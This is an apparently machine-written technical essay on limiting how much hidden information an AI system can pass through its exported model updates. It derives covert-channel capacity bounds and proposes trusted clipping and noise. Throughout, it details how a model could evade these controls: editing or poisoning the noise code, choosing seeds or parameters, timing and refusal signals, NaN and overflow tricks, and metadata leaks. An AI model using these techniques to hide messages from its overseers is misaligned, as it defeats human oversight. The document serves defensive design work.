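# Who adds the noise: trusted clipping and unpredictable randomness for an AI system's exported model updates

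## The capacity bound and the premises it rests on

A machine-learning model consists of numbers called parameters, and training changes them. A system that trains on data it has gathered itself can share what it learned by exporting only a model update, which is a list of d numbers giving the change in each parameter. Others add the update to their own copy of the model without seeing the data. Federated learning, in which many phones or organisations train one shared model under a central server, works this way. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting where each participant keeps its raw data and sends only "focused updates", narrowed to what the learning task needs. Google's Gboard phone keyboard was an early large application.

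Whoever controls the training can hide a message in a model update by shifting its numbers slightly, so that a reader who knows the scheme can recover the message while the model works as well as before. Security engineers call such a path a covert channel. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a covert channel as one that two parties use together to pass information in breach of a system's security policy while staying within their access rights. Model updates meet the last condition because the system is allowed to export them. *Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems* (Costa, Pinelli and colleagues, 2021) describes how one participant in federated training could pass a single bit to another through the shared model, with negligible effect on everyone else.

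One defence is to limit the norm of each update and then add random noise to it. Information theory gives an upper bound on the number of bits the update can then carry, however the sender encodes them. The bound can be very low, but it depends on several conditions that do not appear in the formula.

### A robot that exports one update a night

For example, a warehouse robot might train on board on its own experience. Its only link to the outside is a gateway that it does not control. Each night the robot sends the gateway one update of d = 1,000,000 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the update is 32 million bits, or four megabytes. If the gateway forwarded it unchanged, a large part of those bits could carry a message.

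In the simplest arrangement, the gateway itself runs the protective step, called the mechanism here. It first computes the update's length (the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). If the length exceeds a fixed maximum, the clip norm C, the gateway clips the update by multiplying all d numbers by the same factor so that the length becomes exactly C. Shorter updates stay as they are. The gateway then adds independent random noise to each number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. Finally, it rounds the results and releases them.

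The analysis treats the robot as a sender that wants to hide a message in its update, and whoever reads the released update as a recipient who may know in advance how to decode it. This is a worst case to design against and doesn't imply that any actual robot is trying to hide messages. The quantity of interest is the covert capacity, the greatest average number of bits per update that the sender and recipient could pass reliably over many updates.

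The standard case from here on has C = 1 and σ = 1. The noise then has a typical length of σ√d = 1,000, while the update's length is at most 1. Some information still gets through, because the noise is spread over a million directions and the recipient may know which few to examine. Along any single direction, the noise has a typical size of only 1, no bigger than the largest signal.

### Deriving the bound

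Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the capacity of a noisy channel equals the greatest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out. Mutual information measures how much the recipient's uncertainty about the input falls on seeing the output. Write x for the clipped update, z for the noise and y = x + z for their sum. The mutual information is the entropy (roughly, the amount of uncertainty) of y, minus the entropy that y still has for someone who knows x. For that person only the noise remains uncertain, and its entropy is fixed:

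h(z) = (d/2) · log₂(2πeσ²)

The sender can therefore gain only by making y more varied, and the clip restricts how far that can go. Since the squared length of x never exceeds C², the variances of the d numbers in y add up to at most C² + dσ². Among all distributions with a given total variance, a Gaussian that spreads the variance equally over the d numbers has the greatest entropy, so

h(y) ≤ (d/2) · log₂(2πe(σ² + C²/d))

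Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the bound:

covert capacity ≤ (d/2) · log₂(1 + C²/(dσ²)) bits per update

This setup is equivalent to sending a signal over d parallel Gaussian channels, with a total power budget of C² divided among them and noise of power σ² in each. Because ln(1 + u) is never greater than u, the capacity expression never exceeds C²/(2σ² ln 2) for any d. The final rounding doesn't affect this bound, since processing y after the noise is added cannot add information about x.

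In the standard case, the bound is 0.72 bits per update. The number of parameters has little effect on it. With C = σ = 1, the formula gives 0.50 bits for d = 1, 0.718 for d = 100 and 0.721 for d = 1,000,000. A larger model gives the sender more places to hide a signal but doesn't raise the limit on the signal's total power. The noise scale σ has a large effect because the formula uses its square. Cutting σ to 0.1 raises the bound to about 72 bits, and raising σ to 10 lowers it to 0.007 bits.

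This upper bound is nearly exact. Rassouli and Clerckx (2014), in *On the Capacity of Vector Gaussian Channels With Bounded Inputs*, studied radio transmitters whose signal vectors have limited length, which is mathematically the same situation as clipped updates. They give the same formula as a "trivial upper bound" and show that the true capacity approaches C²/(2σ²) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) when C²/σ² is small compared with d. In the robot's case, C²/σ² is one millionth of d. Dytso, Al and colleagues (2018), in *On the Capacity of the Peak Power Constrained Vector Gaussian Channel*, proved that when C/σ is no greater than √d, a sender does best to use the full permitted length every time and spread its signals evenly over all directions. Here C/σ is 1 and √d is 1,000, so the condition holds. A patient sender with good codes could therefore come very close to 0.72 bits, and the designer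 should not count on any safety margin in that figure.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) carry the result over to federated learning in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*. They consider a server that tries to rebuild a participant's training data from its updates, and they treat the parameters as a communication channel between the participant and the server. Without noise, their model gives no finite limit on the leak. With clipping and Gaussian noise, the ceiling is C²/σ² nats for a single clipped vector, or 1.44 bits in the standard case. This is twice the figure above because their proof drops a factor of one half, but the looser ceiling is still valid. They also show that the limits add up, so n updates with a ceiling of κ each can leak at most n·κ in total.

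### An average over many updates

At 0.72 bits a night, the robot could leak about 263 bits, or 33 bytes, in a year. Leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take about 355 nights. Leaking a model with a million 32-bit parameters would take about 120,000 years, so the bound gives strong protection against the theft of large amounts of data.

Capacity is the rate at which messages can get through almost free of error over a long series of updates. It is not a guarantee about a short message on any particular night. Suppose the message is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. In the standard case, a recipient who sees one update can guess the answer correctly up to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the sender repeats the answer on four nights, the figure rises to nearly 98%. A capacity below one bit therefore doesn't rule out harm when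 one bit is all the recipient needs.

Earlier work on covert channels addressed this problem. Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued that capacity alone cannot measure how vulnerable a system is, and added a "small message criterion" to cover brief leaks. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes between systems whose security fails once a small, fixed amount of information escapes and those whose security fails only under a sufficiently fast, continuous leak. The robot's category depends on what it could leak. For video footage from the warehouse, 0.72 bits a night is negligible. If the stakes are a door code or an agreed signal to begin something, the designer has to consider the odds of a correct guess after a few nights, and may well want more noise or fewer exports.

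### The same operations in differential privacy

Machine learning already uses clipping and Gaussian noise routinely for a different purpose, differential privacy (DP), which is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of a released result. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (Kalinin and Pagh, 2026) describes the released information as having "roughly the same distribution" for two datasets that differ in a single record. The standard method for training with DP, DP-SGD, clips each training example's contribution to a step and adds Gaussian noise to the total. The privacy budget, ε, measures the strength of the guarantee. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can infer about a single record.

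The arithmetic is the same as in the usual differential privacy (DP) setting, but the sender's interests differ. Garfinkel and Leclerc, who worked on the privacy system for the 2020 US census, describe the usual setting in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) as having two parties, a sender and a receiver who is also the adversary. Their sender is the Census Bureau, which wants the protection to work, whereas the robot is a sender on the receiver's side.

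In one of the experiments by Tan and colleagues, DP-SGD with batches of 64 examples, a clip norm of 1 and a noise scale of 0.8 achieved a privacy budget of ε = 1.7. Their formula puts the information ceiling for the same settings at 100 nats, or 144 bits, for each of 10,000 training steps. The two results are consistent because ε protects one record at a time, while the ceiling covers all the information that passes. But the 144-bit ceiling assumes an honest sender. The formula multiplies the ceiling for one example by 64, which is right when the examples are independent and their contributions point in various directions. A hostile sender could make all 64 point the same way, giving the total 64 times the power that the formula assumes. For the robot, the clip therefore has to apply to the whole update, as the 0.72-bit figure assumes.

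In both settings, some information has to get through for the release to be useful. The mechanism limits lessons and messages alike, so the ceiling of 0.72 bits a night applies to everything in the robot's update, including what its owners want. They have to pool many updates to get a usable lesson despite the noise. When Tan and colleagues raised the permitted information from 50 to 300 nats per step, in tests on four image datasets and four network designs, both accuracy and the attacker's success at rebuilding the training data increased. They added the noise to the data rather than the update, but the same kind of trade-off applies to updates for any choice of C and σ.

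### Six premises

The derivation relies on assumptions as well as the values of C, σ and d. Rassouli and Clerckx assume that the noise is independent of the input and independent across transmissions. Tan and colleagues assume that the participant communicates with the server only through the parameters. These assumptions are uncontroversial for a radio transmitter or a phone that follows the protocol, but when the sender is looking for a way around them, someone has to ensure that each one holds. The robot's case requires six assumptions.

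1. Everything the robot exports passes through the mechanism. The formula covers only the d released numbers, so any second path, such as the time at which the robot hands over its update, adds capacity on top of the 0.72 bits.

2. The clip holds for the very update that the gateway releases. The derivation sets the sender's power at no more than C², and a longer vector at the moment when the noise goes in has more power than that.

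3. The sender does not know the noise before it commits its update. The derivation treats x and z as independent, which fails if the sender can foresee z and shape x to suit it.

4. The recipient never learns the noise. The entropy h(z) comes off the total because the recipient is uncertain about z, and a recipient who knew z could subtract it and recover the clipped update.

5. Each update gets one fresh draw of noise that nobody selects. The nightly limits add up only if the draws are independent, and a party that may choose among several draws can send information through the choice.

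6. The sampler draws from the stated distribution. The value of h(z) belongs to an exact Gaussian, whereas naive sampling programs, as Kalinin and Pagh note, can leave detectable "holes" among the values they produce.

Computers complicate the last four of these because they usually stretch a short secret into a long stream of random-looking numbers instead of drawing each number from a physical source. The noise is then unpredictable only to someone who doesn't have the secret and can't compute it.

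A DP deployment treats the recipient as the adversary, so its engineers already have to sample the noise correctly and keep it secret from the recipient. They can usually take the other premises on trust, because an honest data holder has no reason to bypass its own clipping, look at the noise before choosing an update, or redraw the noise until it gets a convenient value. An AI system trying to pass a message through its updates would have a reason to do all three.

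## What counts as outside the model's influence

The capacity bound holds only if the sender cannot affect the clipping or the source of noise. In the robot's case, the gateway supplies both because it is a separate component. But even a model that runs on a different computer from the gateway may have written the gateway's code, or may supply a number that the gateway uses to set the noise. Designers therefore need a test for whether a component is outside the model's influence.

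The derivation of the bound suggests one. It assumes that the release depends on the robot only through the vector x that the robot hands over. The mechanism is therefore outside the model's influence if, for a given x, nothing else that the model does or has done can change the probabilities of what the recipient sees. In symbols, for every action a open to the model,

P(observation | x, a) = P(observation | x)

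The observation includes the released numbers, when they appear, and whether they appear at all. The actions include past ones, such as writing code last year.

### Four routes

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google design for learning from the data of many devices, and sorts possible adversaries by what each one controls. One adversary writes the queries, another sets the privacy policy and its parameters, another writes the server's software, and another operates that software and can restart it or run it twice. An AI model could end up with any of these powers. Together, they amount to four ways to influence a mechanism that clips and adds noise.

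The most direct way for an AI system to influence the mechanism is to run code in the same process. Code in one process shares memory, so the system may be able to read the noise or overwrite the clip norm. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan demonstrated the problem in *Differential Privacy Under Fire* on PINQ, a framework that lets outsiders run their own queries on a private database and adds noise to the answers. Their test query kept a running count in a shared variable as it went through the records, then printed the exact count next to the noisy answer, so even correctly added noise protected nothing. In Airavat, another system they examined, outsiders supply only the code that processes single records, while the system's own fixed code clips each result to a declared range and adds the noise. The robot and its gateway divide the work in the same way.

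A model can also influence a mechanism by writing or editing its code. *PEEL* (Shuai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls the equivalent attack on privacy systems "rule poisoning". The attacker changes the code or settings of the program that randomises a device's data, but the device still reports the same privacy budget, so an auditor who checks only that budget finds nothing wrong.

The third way a model could gain influence is by setting the parameters. A model that can lower the noise scale from 1 to 0.1 raises the bound from 0.72 to 72 bits without changing any code. A model that picks the seed can compute the noise in advance. The number of exports matters as much, since a hundred exports a night at 0.72 bits each also allow 72 bits. *Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024) shows how an outsider can gain control of such a count. The noise code ran inside a trusted execution environment, a processor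 feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and kept its remaining privacy budget in an encrypted, signed file. The attacker couldn't read or forge the file, but could supply an old copy from before any of the budget was spent. The program then answered more queries than the budget allowed, and the attacker averaged the answers to remove the noise.

The last route is to cause crashes, delays or retries. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a query that always returns zero but takes an hour if a certain person's record has a certain property, and less than a second otherwise. The waiting time therefore reveals whether the record has that property, even though the answer is always the same. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) builds on a definition that addresses this by requiring the output and running time together to satisfy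 differential privacy. Refusals can also leak information. When untrusted code in Airavat tried to write to a shared variable, the system rejected the whole query, and the person who submitted it could see the rejection.

These effects are large compared with the robot's ceiling of 0.72 bits a night. If the gateway forwards each update as soon as it arrives, and the robot can send it in any minute of an eight-hour night, the choice among 480 minutes carries up to 8.9 bits. If the robot can only decide whether to export at all, the ceiling rises to 1.41 bits, because a missing update is one more signal and no noise obscures it.

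Haeberlen and colleagues built Fuzz, a system that closes the timing route. Each piece of untrusted code gets a fixed amount of time. If it finishes early, Fuzz holds the result back until the time is up. If it runs late, Fuzz stops it and uses a default value, which must lie in the range the code could have returned. A gateway could do the same by releasing at a fixed hour and treating a missing or malformed update as a vector of zeros. The recipient would then get pure noise, as it would after a night when the robot learned nothing. Since a vector of zeros is within the clip norm, the bound already covers it.

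This remedy assumes that the recipient sees only what comes over the network. Haeberlen and colleagues consider covert channels practically impossible to eliminate when the adversary can run other programs on the same computer, because processor load, disk activity and the state of the cache all leak information.

### An adaptive clip norm and a reviewed sampler

A harder case to classify is a gateway that sets each night's clip norm to the median length of the robot's last 30 updates, measured before clipping. This fails the test because earlier updates now affect tonight's release in a way that tonight's x does not account for. The aim is still sensible, since a clip norm far below the usual length discards most of a lesson and one far above it allows needless power.

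If the noise scale stays at 1, a robot that sends long updates for a few weeks can push the clip norm to 10, where the bound is 72 bits. Scaling the noise along with the clip norm keeps their ratio fixed and the formula at 0.72 bits, but the robot can then send information through the noise scale itself. The release contains a million noisy numbers, from which a recipient can estimate the noise scale to within about 0.07%. If the robot can steer the clip norm between 1 and 2, the recipient can easily tell apart settings that differ by 1%. That range contains about 70 such settings, so each change of setting can carry about 6 bits.

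A clip norm is outside the model's influence if it is fixed in advance or computed from data that the robot cannot affect. A designer can also allow some adaptation and count the bits it adds. If the gateway chooses among four announced clip norms once a month and scales the noise to match, the choice adds at most 2 bits a month to the roughly 22 bits that thirty updates allow.

The other hard case is a noise sampler that an earlier version of the model wrote and people then reviewed. The earlier version could not have predicted what a later one would try to send, but it could have left a flaw that makes the noise easier to predict or remove, which a later version could detect and use. If the sampler draws from exactly the right distribution, it doesn't matter who wrote it, because the recipient can't distinguish its output from that of any other correct sampler. The model can therefore influence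 the noise only through flaws that reviewers would miss.

Whether the sampler counts as outside the model's influence therefore depends on how well it was checked. Reading the code is weak evidence if the flaw is the kind that looks correct, and weaker still if the reviewers relied on the same model to explain the code. Checks that the model had no part in, such as a comparison with an independently written sampler or a mathematical proof, are stronger evidence. Until such a check exists, it is safer to count the sampler as inside the model's influence. The model must also be unable to edit the code after the review, since the review would not cover the changes.

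A small trusted component helps because people can check a few hundred lines of code far more thoroughly than a large system, but it is easy to leave too much out of it. Eichner and colleagues require proof of exactly which code ran wherever that code affects privacy, and they exempt parts such as the one that schedules analyses. The exemption is reasonable for their purpose, but a sender could use the schedule to pass a message, so here the scheduling code has to be inside the trusted component.

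### The Sealed Inference Frame

*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (Tiwari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws this boundary explicitly and quantifies what can cross it. The paper describes the Sealed Inference Frame (SIF), a system for online advertising. Business advertisers want to know the size and industry of a website visitor's employer, and the visitor's job function and seniority. In SIF, a model inside the visitor's browser guesses these four attributes and releases a coarse label. The advertising company updates the model every week, and the website's owner has no practical way to inspect it, so the paper assumes that the model may be malicious.

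They divide the software into three tiers:

- T0, the collector, is a short script in the website's own page. It reads the visitor's consent settings, starts the next tier and places the final label in the advertising auction.
- T1, the bridge, runs in a separate frame that the advertising company serves. It downloads the model, reads the device's characteristics and holds the secret from which it computes the noise. It adds the noise to the model's label, checks the result against a list of permitted values and passes it to T0.
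- T2, the sealed worker, runs the model. The browser blocks all its network access, so it can communicate only by sending messages to T1.

A page could send out a message by navigating to a new address that contains it, and no browser policy prevents this. Using a worker, which is a background program without a page of its own, avoids the problem because a worker has no address to change. T0 and T1 together are a few hundred lines of code that rarely change, and their design calls for reviewing those lines and pinning them by hash so that any alteration can be detected.

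The noise is randomised response. For an attribute with k possible values, T1 keeps the model's value with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise substitutes one of the others at random. Their Proposition 2 states that any T2, however malicious, can send at most the following number of bits per website per week, added up over the four attributes:

log₂ k + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(k − 1))

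The proof takes two steps. T1 passes the model's only output through a known noisy channel once a week, and the capacities of independent channels add up. With ε = 3 for each attribute, the formula gives these values:

| Attribute | Possible values (k) | Chance of keeping the model's value (p) | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation size | 4 | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| Seniority | 5 | 0.83 | 1.34 |
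| Job function | 10 | 0.69 | 1.45 |
| Industry | 20 | 0.51 | 1.26 |

The unrounded capacities add up to 5.28 bits, which agrees with the figure of about 5.3 that Tiwari and colleagues report.

If the model randomised its own label, the proposition would no longer apply, because a malicious model could leave out the noise. The permitted list would then be the only limit. It allows 4 × 5 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 combinations, or log₂(4000) ≈ 12 bits a week, which is a little more than double the limit with trusted noise. The noise matters more when the output format is less restrictive. The robot's output is a million 32-bit numbers, so without trustworthy noise its limit would rise from 0.72 bits to as many as 32 million.

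SIF does well on most of the four routes. The model runs in its own worker, cannot edit the bridge, and can send timing signals outside only through the bridge. However, the advertising company supplies both the model and the bridge, so this boundary protects against a bad model update but not against the company itself. Guarding against the company depends on reviewing and pinning the bridge.

It is less clear whether the parameters are outside the model's influence. To protect people in small organisations, SIF drops any label value that fewer than 30 employees would be expected to share, and it estimates that number from "the model's prior", its view of how common each value is. Proposition 2 takes the list of allowed values as given, but an untrusted model could shape the list if it could supply a new prior for each release. For industry, it could restrict the list to one of ten separate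 pairs of values, then send a noisy choice within that pair. The recipient would identify the pair without error, so the release would carry about 4.0 bits instead of 1.26. Across all four attributes, the total would exceed 10 bits. Tiwari and colleagues require the list to depend only on the type of organisation and never on the person, but for the bound to hold against a malicious model, the bridge would have to enforce this with its own fixed table.

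The 5.3-bit figure also applies only to a single week. T1 draws the noise for each label value once for a given website and visitor, then reuses it whenever that value returns, so that observers cannot average it away. This reuse breaks the fifth premise, under which the limits for separate releases add up. Over many weeks a recipient could learn how T1 alters each value, and the average leak could rise above 5.3 bits a week, though never above 12. Tiwari and colleagues estimate that an 18-bit browser fingerprint would take more than three weeks to leak, but their estimate assumes that T1 draws fresh noise each time.

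SIF is a design with proofs, and Tiwari and colleagues report no deployment. They measured where it could run by surveying popular websites on 12 September 2026, and found that 88.8% of the 7,969 they could reach would allow the bridge's frame to load. They have not yet tested how well a model can guess the attributes, but plan to do so with a panel of volunteers.

### Who holds the randomiser

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes the main forms of DP by where the noise is added. In central DP, participants send their data or updates to a trusted server, which adds the noise before releasing a result. In local DP, each participant randomises its own data before sending it. In distributed DP, participants send encoded reports to a secure computation, such as a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the total, and the server receives only the output.

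Local DP requires the least trust from the person whose data it protects, because the collector never receives the raw data, but it is less accurate than central DP. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the error in counting how many of n users have some property as about 1/ε in central DP and √n/ε in local DP. With a million users, the local error is a thousand times greater.

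Local DP is the worst choice when the robot sending the updates is under suspicion, because the robot would be running the mechanism meant to restrain it. The gateway is a form of central DP, even though it handles one robot's updates and may sit next to that robot.

Distributed DP falls in between, and its safety depends on how many participants cooperate. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) explains that one participant's noise is usually too weak to protect it, but the combined noise is sufficient. A robot that left out its own share would still be covered by the others' noise. But Wang and colleagues note that if half the users withhold their noise, the protection falls by half, and the usual remedy is for each honest user to add twice as much. In the standard case, halving the noise power would raise the ceiling on one robot's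 message from 0.72 to 1.44 bits. The remedy requires an upper limit on the number of dishonest participants, which is hard to justify for a fleet of robots that all run copies of the same model, because if one copy withholds its noise, the others may well do the same, leaving no noise at all.

Researchers have studied participants who abuse control of their own randomiser, mainly because these participants could corrupt the statistics. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) compares users who lie about their data but randomise it honestly with users who bypass the randomiser and send whatever message does the most harm. If m of n users lie about their data, they can shift the result by about m/n. In a survey of which words people type, m users who bypass the randomiser can shift it by about √w/ε times as much, where w is the number of words in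 the dictionary and ε is the privacy parameter.

With a million users, a dictionary of 10,000 words and ε = 1, a thousand liars shift the result by about 0.1%, and a thousand users who bypass the randomiser shift it by about 10%. For averages of model updates of limited length, bypassing the randomiser multiplies the shift by about 1/ε, a factor that doesn't grow with the number of parameters. In both tasks, the noise hides most of each person's signal, so the collector has to amplify what is left, and it amplifies a dishonest message by the same amount. Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved that no accurate protocol in which each user sends a single message can avoid this. They recommend enforcing correct randomisation, for instance by software attestation (a signed report of which program a device is running).

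For the collector, checking messages for tampering is no substitute for controlling the randomiser. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) attributes the weakness of local DP to its reliance on "user-controlled perturbations". In experiments on counting triangles in networks, *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) found no effective way to separate poisoned reports from honestly randomised ones once they are mixed. However, a method by Shuai and colleagues detected poisoning more accurately than four earlier defences in their tests. It re-encodes each report so that tampering disturbs a pattern that honest reports share, but a sender with a hidden message can take care to fit that pattern. Encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key, so a robot that supplied its own "noise" could use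 numbers that pass any practical test for a Gaussian distribution and still carry a message to the recipient.

Nobody in this literature has caught an AI system tampering with its noise. The attackers that Cheu, Smith and Ullman and Shuai and colleagues consider are corrupted devices in a mathematical model, Haeberlen and colleagues wrote their hostile queries themselves, and the malicious model in SIF is a worst-case assumption. The lack of cases is a fair objection to assuming a motive, but a model that writes the noise code can also write a faulty sampler by accident. Models already write code for research on these systems. Tiwari and colleagues state in their acknowledgements that large language models wrote SIF's web crawler, simulation and analysis code, and that the researchers reviewed all of it.

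## Clipping that the model cannot evade

Even correctly generated noise is not enough if the update can be longer than the formula assumes. In the standard case, if faulty clipping lets through an update of length 10, the ceiling on what it can carry rises from 0.72 bits to about 72, and at length 100 the ceiling is about 7,200 bits. An update of length 1,000 is as strong as the noise and can carry up to 500,000 bits in a single night. One 32-bit number exported beside the update without noise can carry 32 bits, about 44 times the limit for the million numbers that went through the mechanism.

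The gateway runs the clipping code, so the robot can't change it. But the robot still chooses the input, and code that handles every honest update correctly may fail on an update designed to break it.

### Seven steps in a fixed order

A careful gateway would process each update as follows.

1. Check the format. The gateway accepts exactly one million numbers, in a fixed order and encoding. Compressed formats are risky here. A format that lists only the 1,000 parameters that changed most also tells the recipient which 1,000 they are, and that choice alone can carry about 11,400 bits.

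2. Reject invalid values. Floating-point formats have special codes for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero. NaN plus noise is still NaN, and infinity plus noise is still infinity, so a pattern of such values would pass through the noise intact. NaN can also switch off the clip. A computer treats the comparison "NaN is greater than C" as false, so a program that shortens an update only when its length is greater than C would leave this one alone.

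3. Compute the length in arithmetic that cannot overflow or lose small terms.

4. Scale the update down if its length exceeds C, rounding every number towards zero so that the rounding cannot lengthen the update again.

5. Add fresh noise to every number, including the zeros.

6. Round the results to a fixed grid.

7. Release those numbers and nothing else.

If an update fails either of the first two checks, the gateway replaces it with a vector of zeros, as it does for a missing update, and continues from step 5.

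Rounding can make step 3 fail. Suppose that all million numbers are equal and that the gateway adds up their squares one at a time in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. After 256 squares, the total stops growing because each new square is too small to change the rounded total. The gateway then underestimates the length by a factor of 62.5, so an update of length 62.5 would pass as one of length 1, with a ceiling of about 2,800 bits. In the usual 32-bit format, the total stops growing only after about 16.8 million squares. That is enough for the robot, but not for a simple running total over a billion parameters.

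Whole numbers avoid this problem because adding them is exact. The gateway can express each number as a whole-number multiple of 1/32,768 and sum the squares of those whole numbers. But an integer counter wraps round to zero when it exceeds its maximum. If each of the update's million numbers is 1 or −1, the update's length is 1,000, yet a 32-bit counter of the squares would end at zero. The gateway would then let the update through unclipped, and the robot could encode a message in the million signs. A 64-bit counter is safe if the gateway also rejects any number outside the range from −64 to 64, because the sum of a million squares then cannot reach the counter's maximum.

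Kalinin and Pagh point out that rounding an update before adding noise can increase the quantity the noise is supposed to hide. If the gateway clipped an update to length 1 and then rounded each number to the nearest hundredth, numbers just above 0.005 would become 0.01, so the length could double and raise the ceiling to 2.9 bits. Rounding after adding the noise avoids this problem.

### Outputs beside the update

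Training produces other data besides parameter changes, and software often exports it by default. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the mean and variance of the signals passing through them. A network with 1,000 such signals has 2,000 of these averages, or 64,000 bits at 32 bits each. If the recipient needs them, the robot can include their changes in the vector that the gateway clips. The ceiling hardly changes, because it barely depends on d, but the averages then share the permitted length with the rest of the vector. Alternatively, the recipient can recompute the averages from its own data.

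The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, also stores data about the training. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Exporting them so that another machine could resume training would add two million numbers to the robot's one million. It is safer to leave the averages on the robot and let the other machine start new ones.

Metadata is smaller but can undo the clipping. Federated learning usually averages the updates, weighted by the number of examples each participant trained on. Suppose the gateway combines updates from several robots and adds noise to the total. A robot that reports ten times as many examples gets ten times the weight, so its signal grows tenfold while the noise stays the same. The gateway should therefore set the weights itself, along with the timestamps, version numbers and file names.

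Diagnostic messages can also leak information. A flag showing whether the gateway clipped tonight's update can carry one bit, which is more than the entire noisy update can carry. An error message that gives the position of the first invalid number can carry almost 20 bits. The gateway's operators may well need these records, but the recipient must not see them.

### Clipping each training example

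DP-SGD already clips each training example's gradient, which is the parameter change computed from that example. A designer might hope this makes a second clip at the gateway unnecessary.

Clipping each example's gradient to length 1 doesn't limit the exported vector to length 1, because that vector combines many examples and many steps. If all 64 contributions in a batch have length 1 and point the same way, the ceiling for one step alone is about 2,950 bits. The optimiser then changes the lengths. Adam divides each number by a measure of its recent size, so a parameter can move by about the learning rate at every step, however small the clipped gradient was. At a learning rate of 0.001, one step can move a million parameters by 0.001 each, giving a vector of length 1. A hundred such steps in the same direction give a length of 100.

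Data releases can have a similar gap. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook release of statistics on how users had interacted with web links. Its privacy guarantee covered single actions, such as one click, rather than everything a person had done. The organisers chose a setting strict enough to give 99% of users close to whole-person protection, but the most active users got less. Likewise, a limit on each example weakens as the number of examples grows, and the robot controls that number.

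A more basic objection is that the training loop runs on the robot, so nothing forces the robot to export the vector its training produced. Clipping each example is still worth doing because it helps protect the people whose data the robot recorded, but only a clip at the gateway limits the message the robot can send.

### Errors in privacy libraries

Experts have made mistakes of this kind in widely used software. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, examined programs that limit each person's value to a fixed range, add up the values and add noise to the total. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the total, which has the same role as the clip norm in the robot's case. The libraries calculated the sensitivity from a formula that is correct for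 exact arithmetic, but computers round and overflow, so one person's data could change the total by much more than the calculated amount.

| Cause | Example | Actual sensitivity relative to the assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 131,073 whole numbers in a 64-bit format | More than 65,000 times |
| A single rounding | n floating-point numbers within a very narrow range | n − 1 times |
| Repeated rounding | About 1.07 billion 64-bit floating-point numbers | 33 times |
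| Order of addition | About 25 million 32-bit floating-point numbers, rearranged | About 8.4 million times |

The single rounding is the least intuitive of these. Floating-point numbers are further apart the larger they are, so a large total has to be rounded to the nearest available value. A tiny change in one record can decide whether the total is rounded up or down. Earlier work had suggested Kahan summation, which tracks rounding errors as they build up, but it doesn't help when a single rounding causes the problem.

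Casacuberta and colleagues showed that these errors defeat the privacy guarantee in practice. In one experiment, they guessed from the noisy total which of two datasets, differing in one record, the program had used, and were right in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. If the program had met its stated guarantee of ε = 0.5, no method could have been right more than about 62% of the time on average. At least one of their attacks worked on each of the libraries from Google, IBM and the OpenDP project.

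They acknowledge that their datasets are contrived, and that an attacker would normally need to choose how the system converts each record into a number. This makes the errors less urgent for an organisation that publishes fixed statistics. But the robot chooses all one million numbers in its update, so its gateway has to handle contrived inputs.

All the maintainers indicated they were working on the problem. Casacuberta and colleagues propose remedies that include checking the range and number of the values beforehand, so that overflow cannot occur. Another remedy is to convert the values to whole numbers, add whole-number noise to their sum, and only then convert back. The gateway procedure above uses the same ideas.

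They found the errors while writing mathematical proofs for the OpenDP library, when they noticed that the arithmetic in the code did not match the proofs. Ordinary tests could easily have missed the errors, which appear only for unusual inputs. Kifer and colleagues stress that tests can reveal a violation of DP but can never prove that there is none. The clipping step is short enough for a full proof, which should cover the number formats as well as the formula.

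### Proving the length of an update nobody can read

The gateway in these examples can read the update, but some systems are designed to prevent that. In secure aggregation, the kind of protocol that distributed DP relies on, the server learns only the total of the encrypted or masked updates, so it cannot clip an individual one. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) does not rely on participants to clip their own updates, because malicious participants won't. It requires each participant to prove that its hidden update's norm is within the limit.

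The proof uses commitments, which hide numbers and prevent the sender from changing them later. The sender commits to every number in the update and to its square, and proves that each square is correct. Anyone can combine the commitments to the squares into a commitment to their sum without revealing the squares. The sender then proves that this sum is below the square of the permitted length. These are zero-knowledge proofs, which let the server verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

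Checking only the sum of squares would fail because of the same wraparound problem. Cryptographic arithmetic starts again from zero at a large prime number. If the prime were 101, an update containing the numbers 10 and 1 would have squares of 100 and 1, and their sum would count as zero. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that each number is small enough that the true sum cannot reach the prime.

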